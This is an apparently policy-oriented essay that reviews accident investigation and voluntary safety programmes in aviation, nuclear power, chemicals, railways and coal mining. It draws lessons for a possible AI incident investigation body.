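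About 90 seconds before the collision on the night of January 29, 2025, the controller had 12 aircraft on his frequencies. He had asked the jet to switch to Runway 33 and told the helicopter crew that it was circling to land there, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor had not positively identified the jet, but said that they had the traffic in sight and took responsibility for keeping clear. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter pilots pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, on a stretch of route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet.

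The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately afterwards. In two urgent recommendations on March 11, about five weeks into the inquiry, the NTSB asked the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using the conflicting runway and to find an alternative route. Three days later the FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts. The NTSB gave this response its highest grade because it went further than the recommendations. The FAA could have made the same change at any time since 2013 without a new regulation or a vote in Congress.

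In January 2026, the NTSB blamed the FAA's placement of the route and listed the agency's failure to carry out earlier recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In, as a contributing factor. The NTSB calculated that ADS-B In could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. According to the full report, the helicopter's ADS-B transmitter was switched on, contrary to the common account, but faulty settings had stopped it from broadcasting. A working transmitter would not have given the jet's crew more information, because the jet had no ADS-B In to receive the signal.

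Congress shares some of the responsibility for the missing equipment. In 2012 it ordered the FAA to start writing a rule that would require ADS-B In at busy airports by 2020. The FAA planned a final rule for 2022, but in 2018 Congress repealed the order and told the agency not to put any resulting rule into effect. The FAA still had its general power to make safety rules but little political encouragement to use it here. It refused the NTSB's requests for narrower requirements in 2023 and again on November 6, 2024, less than three months before the collision.

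During the inquiry, a senior FAA air traffic official testified that the agency now supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions. By January 2026 the FAA had audited its helicopter charts nationwide and removed all of Route 4. It told the NTSB that it had removed the route to improve safety and efficiency, which came close to conceding the main criticism.

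The Senate and the House passed competing bills, and the House version tried to address all 50 recommendations. In late July the NTSB was pressing Congress to reconcile the two bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). On November 17 negotiators announced terms for civilian aircraft but still disagreed over military ones (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). Jason Ambrosi, who leads the largest US pilots' union, said that Congress had to act because the FAA had not.

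The final agreement on the bill, called the ROTOR Act, came on December 7. The bill requires ADS-B In and narrows the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their positions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Routine and training flights would no longer qualify. The FAA would have a year to revise its regulations to match, and the Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the agency's oversight. Congress had not yet passed the compromise as of December 7. ABC News reported that congressional leaders planned to put it in a large year-end package, most likely a government funding bill.

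### Who deserves credit for safer flying

Investigators, regulators and engineers have often needed one another to make flying safer, so it is hard to divide the credit. After the TWA explosion, the NTSB asked the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in fuel tanks. At first much of the industry considered the equipment for this too heavy and expensive for airliners. FAA engineers then developed a lighter system that fills the tank with nitrogen-rich air, and in 2008 the agency required airlines to fit such a system or an equivalent. Operators had until the end of 2017, 21 years after the crash, to finish modifying their existing fleets. The investigation provided much of the reason to develop the system, but many airlines would probably not have paid for it without the rule.

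The alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground has a similar history. Engineers at an equipment manufacturer developed it in the late 1960s, the NTSB pressed for it, and the FAA made it compulsory on large airliners in the mid-1970s. Not all the lives it saved can be credited to investigation, because the engineers had a working device before the rule. But the rule required airlines that had not chosen to buy the alarm to install it.

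The FAA deserves less credit for other rules than their dates suggest. European regulators had adopted a standard similar to the FAA's 25-hour voice recorder rule before the FAA did. Manufacturers that sell in both markets already had a reason to fit the longer-duration recorder, so the American rule probably changed fewer new aircraft than it covers.

Of the examples here, ADS-B In comes closest to testing whether investigation and technology are enough without a binding rule. An expert committee finished technical standards for using it in 2014, but adoption remained voluntary. A regional jet carrying 64 people still did not have it when the jet and an Army helicopter collided in January 2025. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets on low-level flights, and their helmets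 could not play the alarm.

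## Voluntary safety learning in regulated industries

Voluntary adoption left many airliners without ADS-B In, but US airlines have agreed to more than a hundred other safety measures through a voluntary programme. Nuclear and chemical companies have also set up schemes to police themselves. These schemes are the best evidence against two premises of the argument for a regulator: that operators refuse changes that cost them more than they save, and that only rules can get a whole industry to make such changes.

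### Reporting mistakes to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake, and their plane hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the unshared warning among the events that led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has run since 1976.

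Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send ASRS a report of something unsafe, including their own mistakes. The reports go to NASA, which cannot take away anyone's licence. NASA staff remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter as a receipt, and they keep no copy of it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator will not ask NASA for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents.

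The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar data. It can then record the violation, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
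- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, so nobody can avoid the consequences of a crash by reporting it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

According to *CALLBACK*, NASA's ASRS newsletter, ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued over 8,150 safety alerts from more than 2.3 million reports. That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports. The alerts go to whoever could correct the problem, but ASRS cannot make them act. In 2023, it passed on a complaint about confusing pavement at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards but that it would enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

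This change was voluntary, but it required only some paint. Nobody knows how many alerts lead to changes. ASRS figures for 1999 to 2006 show that between 24% and 36% of alerts each year drew any response, and a response may not mean that anything changed.

The system also depends on the regulator. The FAA pays for it, and the waiver attracts reports because the FAA could otherwise suspend a pilot's licence. In an industry without a regulator, there would be no such penalty, but people might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit. A safe harbour for AI incident reports would have to protect them from those instead. The FAA continues to add protections. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order covering certain safety information that industry groups share.

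### The airlines' voluntary safety team

US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and in 1997 the government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to achieve it. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its methods in AeroSafety World (2007). Manufacturers, airlines, unions and government agencies each sent senior officials who could commit their organisations to act. Membership was voluntary, but members were expected to support any measure the group agreed on.

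CAST began with crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Its analysts used ten accident investigation reports from several countries to reconstruct each crash, and listed 106 possible measures. A second team asked whether each measure was technically possible, whether anyone could pay for it, and whether it could avoid a lengthy regulatory process. By October 2007, CAST had completed 40 of the 65 projects it had adopted for all types of accident.

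This is close to what an AI investigation body without a regulator would hope for, because companies made changes in response to accident reports without waiting for a rule. But the changes saved much more than they cost. CAST estimated that they cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years, or about $42 million a year, and reduced accident costs by more than $670 million a year. An operator that bore only about 6% of the cost of accidents would therefore have gained from the average measure. CAST rejected proposals that offered little safety for a lot of money, so its record cannot show whether airlines would voluntarily make a change that cost them more than it saved them.

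The FAA also takes part in CAST and supervises its member airlines. An airline can decline a particular CAST measure, but the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) explains that inspectors check whether airlines have assessed the risks CAST identifies, and may watch an airline more closely if it has not.

Voluntary data can also improve mandatory equipment. Reports from pilots showed that their ground-proximity alarm sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that they were starting to distrust it. CAST adopted two measures to reduce these false alarms, and pilots then reported fewer.

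### What the 83% measures

The FAA says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and attributes the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". People often credit CAST with the fall, and *CAST Safety Enhancements*, an online guide to the programme, omits the other causes and says CAST had reported the 83% figure by 2007. Neither source shows how the figure was calculated.

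Matthews gave a lower figure, 73%, for the end of the 2007 fiscal year, based on a model. CAST's analysts estimated how much each measure would have reduced the risk of each accident in their historical records, then added up the results for the measures in place. The 73% is therefore an estimate of what the measures should achieve, whereas the FAA presents the 83% as a fall that actually happened.

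CAST also changed what it was counting. The commission's target concerned the number of fatal accidents, which averaged 5.3 a year in the baseline period of 1994 to 1996, according to ALPA's *Safer Skies*, from the largest US pilots' union. CAST later adopted "fatality risk", which ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* defines as

sum of (share of the people aboard who died in each accident) ÷ number of flights

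A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, whether the aircraft carried 20 people or 300, and one that kills half the people aboard counts as 0.5. The measure leaves out deliberate attacks, such as those of September 11, 2001.

The ICAO presentation covers 1987 to 2000, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers the later period. Dividing their totals by the number of years each covers gives a rough check on the claim.

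| US airline accidents | 1987–2000 | 2000–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, per year | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Full planeloads of deaths, per year | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Between the two periods, average yearly deaths, measured in planeloads, fell by 81%, while average yearly accidents fell by only about half. The 81% figure doesn't allow for any growth in the number of flights, so a fall of around 83% in fatality risk is believable.

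How much of the decline CAST caused is much less clear. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, used almost the same statistic for domestic jet flights in developed countries. The risk of death per flight was 1 in 1 million in the 1960s, 1 in 13 million in the 1990s and 1 in 70 million from 2000 to 2006. The risk was already more than halving each decade, on average, before CAST existed. The latest fall, of 81%, was faster, so CAST may have helped. But Barnett counted only 15 fatal accidents on scheduled US domestic jets in the 20 years to 2006, so a few more or fewer crashes would noticeably change the estimated risk. CAST also began after an unusually bad run of accidents, when some improvement was likely anyway. The GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's audit agency, warned that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any particular measure worked.

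### Nuclear operators as hostages

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same fault and made a similar mistake, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. By the end of 1979 the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and set standards higher than the law required.

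The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) analyzes events at every US nuclear plant and sends recommendations to all of them. About every two years, it also sends a team, including staff from other nuclear companies, to inspect each plant and check whether it has acted on them. INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it discloses them to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting. There, the head of a badly run plant has to face executives whose own businesses could be ruined by an accident at that plant. The grades also affect the premiums that plants pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the companies jointly own.

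In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical nuclear plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its potential output and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2010, he said, a typical plant produced more than 91% and had none. Every US nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with. The improvement may also reflect the tighter rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced after Three Mile Island, and the large amount of money owners lose when a reactor is idle.

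The classic study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees argued that peer pressure worked because the companies believed another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere. But he also thought INPO needed the NRC in the background, and events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania support this view. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment that traced the problem beyond the operators to senior managers, and the company's two top executives soon left.

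Even together, INPO and the NRC can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although both organisations had been inspecting the plant for years.

INPO also benefited from limited competition among its early members, which would be hard to reproduce in AI. Most were regional monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another. There are few frontier AI developers, but they compete directly, and one company's accident might send customers to its rivals.

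### Promises in the chemical industry

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, soon after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The main US trade association adopted it a few years later and required its members to sign up. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters, but throughout the 1990s the association did not require outside inspectors to check compliance.

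King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme kept their commitments on pollution. They used the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 US facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse records had also been more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation.

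Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger suggests that the result depends on who suffers the harm. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which covered nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2005, they estimated that membership cut accidents by about 69%. These results are what we would expect if operators voluntarily make only the changes that benefit the company, since an explosion damages its own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

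The accident estimate depends on an assumption that may not hold. Companies chose whether to join, so the researchers had to isolate the effect of membership statistically. They assumed that government pressure over pollution influenced a company's decision to join but had no separate effect on accidents at its plants. If that pressure also made companies more careful in general, the estimate overstates the programme's effect on safety.

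*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. The study followed US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to finding and disclosing their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were the least likely to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could add to ordinary enforcement but could not replace it.

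### Learning from other companies' accidents

An investigation body that cannot order changes relies on companies learning from other companies' accidents. Several studies have found that companies do learn this way, with a company's safety record improving as accidents accumulate elsewhere in its industry.

In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned mainly from their own experience when their accident record was close to what they had come to expect, and more from other railroads when it was much better or worse. If the same holds elsewhere, a company whose safety record is close to what it expects may pay little attention to a report on a competitor's accident.

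In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Madsen found that US coal mines became better at preventing disasters both after their own accidents and after disasters at other mines. But a mining disaster also brings more inspections and sometimes new laws, which can make other mines safer even if their managers have learned nothing.

Federal safety regulators oversaw the railroads and the mines throughout both studies. The rocket launch industry comes closer to having no safety rules, since governments have generally licensed private launches to protect the public and left operators to ensure that their rockets reach orbit. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that launch organisations around the world learned more from failures than from successes. But a failed launch usually destroys the operator's own rocket and its customer's satellite, so the operator has a strong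 reason to find out why it failed.

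## Railways and coal mines before and after binding safety rules

Most industries in which researchers have measured voluntary learning already had a regulator. Railways and coal mines are a better test, because government investigators worked in both for decades before anyone could order companies to act on their findings. Parliament gave the British government power over railways already in operation in 1889. In the United States, Congress gave mine inspectors strong powers in 1969, and in 2008 it required railroads to install automatic train control.

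### British inspectors who could only recommend

Britain's first railway inspectors took up their posts under an Act of August 10, 1840, according to a history by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), today's rail regulator. They worked for the Board of Trade, a government department. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*, in the Irish Statute Book, let them gather evidence by entering railway premises, summoning staff and demanding company papers. Anyone who withheld a document risked a fine of up to £10 a day. Companies had to report every accident that killed or injured anyone, and the Board of Trade published the inspectors' reports. But the Act denied inspectors "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company".

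The Board of Trade could refuse to let a new line open until it was safe. On lines already in use it could only recommend changes. But when a company asked Parliament for new powers, the Board sometimes held up its bill until the company agreed to improve its existing lines.

The inspectors kept returning to the same three improvements:

- **The block system** divides a line into sections. Signalmen in touch by telegraph admit a train to a section only after the previous train has left it. Before this, they simply waited a few minutes between trains.
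- **Interlocking** links the levers for signals and points, so that a signalman cannot signal a train forward when the points are set against it.
- **Continuous brakes** act along the whole train and can be worked from the engine. An automatic continuous brake also applies itself if the train breaks apart.

In 1854 the Board sent companies a circular recommending the block system, and in 1858 it sent another asking for more brake power. In 1877 it set out the conditions that a good brake should meet. Parliament helped publicize how far companies complied. The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, &c.) 1873* required each company to report how many places met the inspectors' usual requirements for interlocking and how many did not. A law of 1878 required similar returns on brakes. These laws came close to compelling companies to reply to the Board's recommendations.

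The returns, which politicians quoted in Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, show how far the companies went without an order.

| Date | Equipment | Share equipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 | Block system, all UK lines | About 4,500 of 15,000 miles (30%) |
| End of 1885 | Block system, double-track lines only | 9,583 of 10,479 miles (91%) |
| 1879 | Continuous brakes of any kind, UK | About 20% of engines and 27% of carriages |
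| 1889 | Continuous brakes, England | 82% of vehicles, but only 60% met the Board's conditions |
| 1889 | Continuous brakes of any kind, Scotland | 60% of vehicles |

The two figures for the block system aren't directly comparable, because the later one leaves out single-track lines. Some companies also overstated their use of the system. Francis Channing, a Member of Parliament who campaigned for railway safety, said in 1886 that the Somerset and Dorset Railway had claimed to use it on a single-track line where an official in Bath was actually directing the trains by telegraph. A fatal accident had exposed the arrangement.

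Even so, the companies adopted a lot of equipment that nobody could force them to install on existing lines, and travel became safer. Accidents to trains killed 155 passengers from 1872 to 1875, or about 39 a year, according to figures in Hansard. The average fell to about 20 a year from 1880 to 1885, even though passenger numbers had grown.

Hansard records Tennant, a railway director, telling the Commons in 1879 that companies had at first disliked the block system and interlocking, and had adopted them mainly under pressure from the Board of Trade, which had no direct power to enforce them. He was arguing against a compulsory law on brakes, so he had a reason to praise persuasion. The Board's advice also carried more force than usual because it had a say over new lines and private bills.

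### Why the companies refused

Cost was the most obvious reason. One director said automatic brakes would cost his company up to £80,000 to fit and up to £6,000 a year to maintain. The Great Northern was spending about £120,000 a year to operate the block system.

Accidents cost the companies comparatively little. Channing calculated that running a train for a mile cost a company between 30 and 36 pence, of which compensation for injuries made up a halfpenny at most. In terms of the adoption formula set out earlier, the companies were paying for only a small share of the harm. A director of the Caledonian Railway objected that one recent accident had cost his company £55,000, enough to lower the dividend rate on its shares by about one percentage point. A board might well take notice of a bill that large, but only after the accident.

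Some railway companies could afford very little. According to Hansard, Anthony Mundella, the responsible minister, described two railways that ran side by side, one well equipped and the other as badly equipped as possible. The second had accidents "again and again", paid no dividends and had no interlocking. Mundella's predecessor could do nothing until the company applied to Parliament for new powers, when he insisted on the improvements.

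By 1879 the London and North Western, which carried about a tenth of the country's passengers, had fitted 600 brakes since the Board's circulars, and none of them met the conditions. The company was rich, so cost does not explain this. Its chairman thought that no sane person would trust a train to an automatic brake. Other directors argued, more reasonably, that dozens of designs were competing, that all of them sometimes failed, and that a company that bought too early might have to fit its brakes twice.

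The companies' supporters also objected to regulation on principle. Viscount Bury told the Lords in 1877 that if the government dictated the details of railway management, it would divide responsibility for safety and so make accidents more likely. He argued that companies would stop improving their equipment and do only what the rules required. He could cite Captain Henry Tyler, the chief inspector, who thought it very unwise to make the Board of Trade choose between rival brakes.

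A Royal Commission had meanwhile tested the existing brakes, in which the companies were confident. Guards and drivers could only guess how far a train took to stop. In the trials, express trains travelling at 45 to 48 miles an hour took between 800 and 1,200 yards. These distances surprised railway officials, who immediately conceded that trains needed much more brake power. In 1877 the Commission recommended a law requiring every train to be able to stop within 500 yards. The government instead asked the companies what they would do voluntarily, according to Hansard. Twelve years later, two-fifths of English railway vehicles still had either no continuous brake or one that did not meet the Board's conditions.

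### Armagh

On June 12, 1889, an excursion train full of Sunday school children and other passengers stalled near the top of a long slope outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The railway official in charge decided to take it over the top in two parts, and a crew member uncoupled the last ten vehicles. The train's continuous brake was not automatic, so it stopped working on those vehicles as soon as they were separated from the engine. Only a hand brake and some stones behind the wheels held them. When the front part of the train rolled back slightly and bumped them, they ran a mile and a half down the hill and hit the next passenger train.

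The official report, reproduced in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), records 78 dead and 260 injured. Unlike a modern investigation body, the inspector, General Hutchinson, assigned blame. He ran the same engine up the slope with a similar train, which it pulled without difficulty, and showed that a properly applied hand brake would have held the ten vehicles. He therefore held the official in charge mostly responsible, but he also concluded that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision.

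The company, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, was among those that had done least to adopt safety measures voluntarily, though most of Britain's busy lines had adopted them. It used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles, and the minister admitted, according to Hansard, that none of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements.

Six days after the collision, the new minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, told the Commons that he would consider legislation if the inspector's report supported it (Hansard). Hutchinson reported on July 8. Hicks Beach introduced a bill a week later, and a revised version became law on August 30, 11 weeks after the collision. The Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board of Trade order any railway company to adopt the block system, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes by a fixed date. The Board had to hear the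 company first and take account of the amount of traffic. Another clause helped poor companies pay for the work by letting them borrow beyond their normal limits.

Railway workers often died between the buffers of goods wagons while coupling them. Hicks Beach's first bill would have let the Board require safer couplings, but he had to drop that part to get the bill through. Hansard records that he gave it up because of "very large and persistent opposition". A colleague blamed the private owners of wagons more than the railways. One satisfactory coupling reportedly cost only £1 a wagon, but the wagon owners would have had to pay for it, while the people at risk were shunters employed by the railways. The public also noticed passengers, such as those killed at Armagh, more than shunters.

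Britain now has a separate investigator, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which began work in 2005. It addresses most of its recommendations to the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), and names the company that should act. Regulations made in 2005 require ORR to ensure that the company considers each recommendation and acts on it where appropriate. ORR must then tell the investigators what the company did, or why it did nothing. The company can still decline, but it must explain why to a regulator that can order improvements under health and safety law. The American system has no equivalent for recommendations that the National Transportation Safety Board sends directly to an airline.

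### Coal mines under three laws

Congress created the US Bureau of Mines in 1910 after a series of deadly explosions. The Bureau could study disasters and recommend precautions but could not enforce them. Until 1941, its staff needed the owner's permission to enter a mine. A law passed that year gave federal inspectors the right to enter mines and let the Bureau publish what they found, but mine owners could still ignore its advice.

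A 1952 law gave inspectors limited powers, including ordering miners out when a disaster was imminent, but it exempted small mines. After a 1968 explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, Congress passed a much stronger law in 1969, with mandatory standards, frequent inspections and fines.

This sequence makes it possible to compare publicity with enforcement in one industry. Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, did so with a multiple interrupted time-series analysis, which looks for breaks in a long record of fatality rates at the date of each law. In its standard form, the model is

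fatality rate in year t = a + b × t + sum over the laws of (c × L + d × Y) + error

where a and b describe the trend before the first law. For each law, L is 0 before it takes effect and 1 afterwards, and Y is the number of years since it took effect. Each law has its own c, which measures an immediate change in the rate, and its own d, which measures a change in the trend. A law that saved lives would have a negative c or d, or both.

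Lewis-Beck and Alford found that the laws of 1941 and 1969 significantly reduced the fatality rate. They found no significant reduction from the 1952 law, even though it gave inspectors more power than the 1941 law. The 1941 law, which provided for inspection and publicity but no sanctions, therefore appears to have saved lives, while the weak sanctions added in 1952 did not noticeably help.

One likely explanation is that the first inspectors found many hazards that were cheap to remove, and owners removed them. By 1952 the remaining hazards were harder or more expensive to remove. This explanation fits the study's conclusion that a law's "birth order" affects its success. It also fits *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983), which found no decline in the fatality rate among underground miners between 1950 and 1969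 and a significant decline from 1970 to 1980.

The result for 1941 is less certain than the result for 1969. An interrupted time series cannot separate a law's effect from the effects of other events around the same time, and the United States entered the Second World War that December. The government also seized the soft-coal mines during a strike in 1946 and ran them for about a year under a federal safety code, so some mines briefly had binding rules. Because the 1941 inspectors had a legal right to enter mines, the study supports giving investigators access and letting them publish, but it provides little evidence about investigators who depend on an owner's goodwill.

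The evidence for the 1969 law is stronger, but researchers disagree about how it worked and what it cost. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspections reduced deaths and injuries, but fines had a negligible effect. The fines may have been too small to matter, or owners may have cared more about an inspector's power to stop production.

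Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues found that after a coal mine disaster, other mines in the same state became safer but less productive. The lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the avoided deaths and injuries, as valued by standard estimates. This suggests that some precautions owners resist are poor value for everyone, at least in the rush after a disaster.

### Fifty years of automatic train control

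In August 1969 two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) identifies the collision as the first accident the Board investigated that automatic train control would have prevented. The modern American version, positive train control, stops or slows a train if the crew misses a signal, goes too fast, enters a track work zone without permission or approaches a switch set in the wrong position.

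The NTSB first recommended automatic train control after Darien and kept recommending it for nearly four decades. On September 12, 2008, a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California. Less than five weeks later, on October 16, Congress passed a law requiring positive train control by the end of 2015. It later moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and gave railroads that met certain conditions until the end of 2020 (Sumwalt, 2018).

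CNN (2019) reported that railroads asked for the extra time because of the expense and technical difficulty. In December 2017, two years after the first deadline, an Amtrak train crashed south of Seattle on a new route that did not yet have positive train control, and three people died. The railroads met the final deadline. NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, the last at Carey, Ohio, in 2019. By February 2019, the Board had counted 303 people killed and about 6,800 injured in such accidents.

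The total number of deaths is large, but the average is about six a year across the whole country. KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* puts property damage in these accidents at nearly $385 million by late 2017, or about $8 million a year. A railroad that looked only at its own expected losses had little reason to install an expensive system on thousands of miles of track. These figures also mean that the railroads' complaint about cost deserved a proper answer. Investigators can count the accidents a device would have prevented, but somebody also has to compare that benefit with other uses of the money.

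When the railroads finished, the NTSB closed three of its recommendations as "acceptable action". It had sent one of them to the freight company CSX after a 1996 collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people. CSX eventually did what the investigators asked, but by then federal law required it. In a count of successful recommendations, this would look the same as a voluntary change.

### What the laws took from the investigations

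In all three histories, some expensive changes came only after a binding rule required them. British railway companies did install the block system on most of their double track without such a rule, although it was expensive to run. But it also helped them handle more traffic, as the railway director Sir Joseph Pease told the Commons in 1886, so they benefited from it every day. The main benefit of automatic brakes was preventing accidents, and companies adopted them more slowly and less completely. The companies that held out longest were often poor or unconvinced, and more reports were unlikely to change that.

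The investigators still contributed a great deal to the laws that followed. When Hicks Beach presented his 1889 bill, he used the inspectors' annual report to argue which kinds of accident the block system, interlocking or better brakes might have prevented (Hansard). The brake conditions in the Act closely followed those the Board had published in 1877. Engineers and manufacturers had invented the brakes, but the inspectors had worked out what a brake needed to do, with hundreds of accidents as evidence.

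The US Bureau of Mines played a similar role in coal mining. Its engineers showed in an experimental mine that spreading powdered rock over coal dust could stop an explosion from travelling, and federal laws later required the practice.

The disasters alone might have produced these laws, since legislators tend to act after many people die. But the earlier work probably determined how quickly they could act and what they required. In 1873 the House of Lords debated a bill to make the block system and interlocking compulsory, and opponents said that Parliament would first need a long technical inquiry into every rival method. By 1889 the inspectors and the Royal Commission had largely done that inquiry. The American case is clearer. The NTSB did not publish its report on Chatsworth until January 2010, 15 months after Congress had passed the law, so Congress could not have relied on the Board's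 findings about that collision, but it had nearly 40 years of findings about similar ones.

An AI investigation body could prepare for legislation in the same way, by recording which safeguard would have prevented each incident. It might have to wait decades for a law. Thirty-five years passed between the first British circular on the block system and the power to order it, and 59 years between the founding of the Bureau of Mines and the 1969 law. These cases may also overstate how useful investigation is, because each ended in a law. Investigators in other industries may have gathered equally good evidence that no legislature ever used.

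Legislating before the evidence is ready has its own risks. An Act of 1868 required British trains to have a means of communication between passengers and crew, in a form approved by the Board of Trade. The Board approved one device, the railways adopted it, and the Board soon withdrew its approval, leaving the requirement without effect. Railway directors cited this for years as a reason not to legislate on brakes. The 1889 Act avoided the mistake by setting conditions that brakes had to meet rather than naming a particular brake. Hansard records that when the bill reached the Lords, the government could say that several brakes already in regular use met every condition.

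## Chemical plant and hospital investigators that can only recommend

The investigators who examine chemical accidents in the US and patient safety in English hospitals can demand evidence but cannot order anyone to act on their findings. Both industries have regulators, so neither case matches AI exactly. But the regulators have not acted on some important recommendations, and many other recommendations go to organisations that are free to refuse them.

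### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at industrial plants. Congress created it in 1990, modeling it on the NTSB, and it opened in 1998. Its investigators can enter a plant, inspect equipment and records, and subpoena documents and witnesses. Companies must report a serious release to the Board within eight hours. As in aviation, claimants cannot use the investigators' conclusions in a damages suit.

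Two federal agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace regulator OSHA, must answer the Board's recommendations in writing within 180 days and give reasons for any refusal. Companies and trade associations have no duty to answer.

In mid-May 2026, 116 of the Chemical Safety Board's 1,035 recommendations were open, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026). The Board had closed the other 919, or 89%. As the Board's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* explains, staff evaluate each reply and Board members vote on a status. They may close a recommendation because the recipient did what they asked, or something equivalent or better, but also because the recipient refused or never replied, or because events had made the recommendation irrelevant. The 89% is therefore not a success rate and is not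 comparable to the acceptance rates in aviation.

### Combustible dust

Fine dust from sugar, flour, wood, plastic or metal can explode if it hangs in the air of an enclosed space and a spark ignites it. The first blast often shakes more dust off beams and ducts, which fuels a second, larger one.

In 2003, dust explosions at three American factories killed 14 workers. The Board investigated all three, then searched for others, and in November 2006 it reported 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which had killed 119 people. Private fire-safety standards already described how to prevent such accidents, but the standards were voluntary unless a state or city adopted them in its fire code, and inspectors seldom enforced them. The Board asked OSHA for a national standard covering general industry. OSHA had regulated dust in grain-handling plants since 1987, and deaths in grain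 explosions had fallen.

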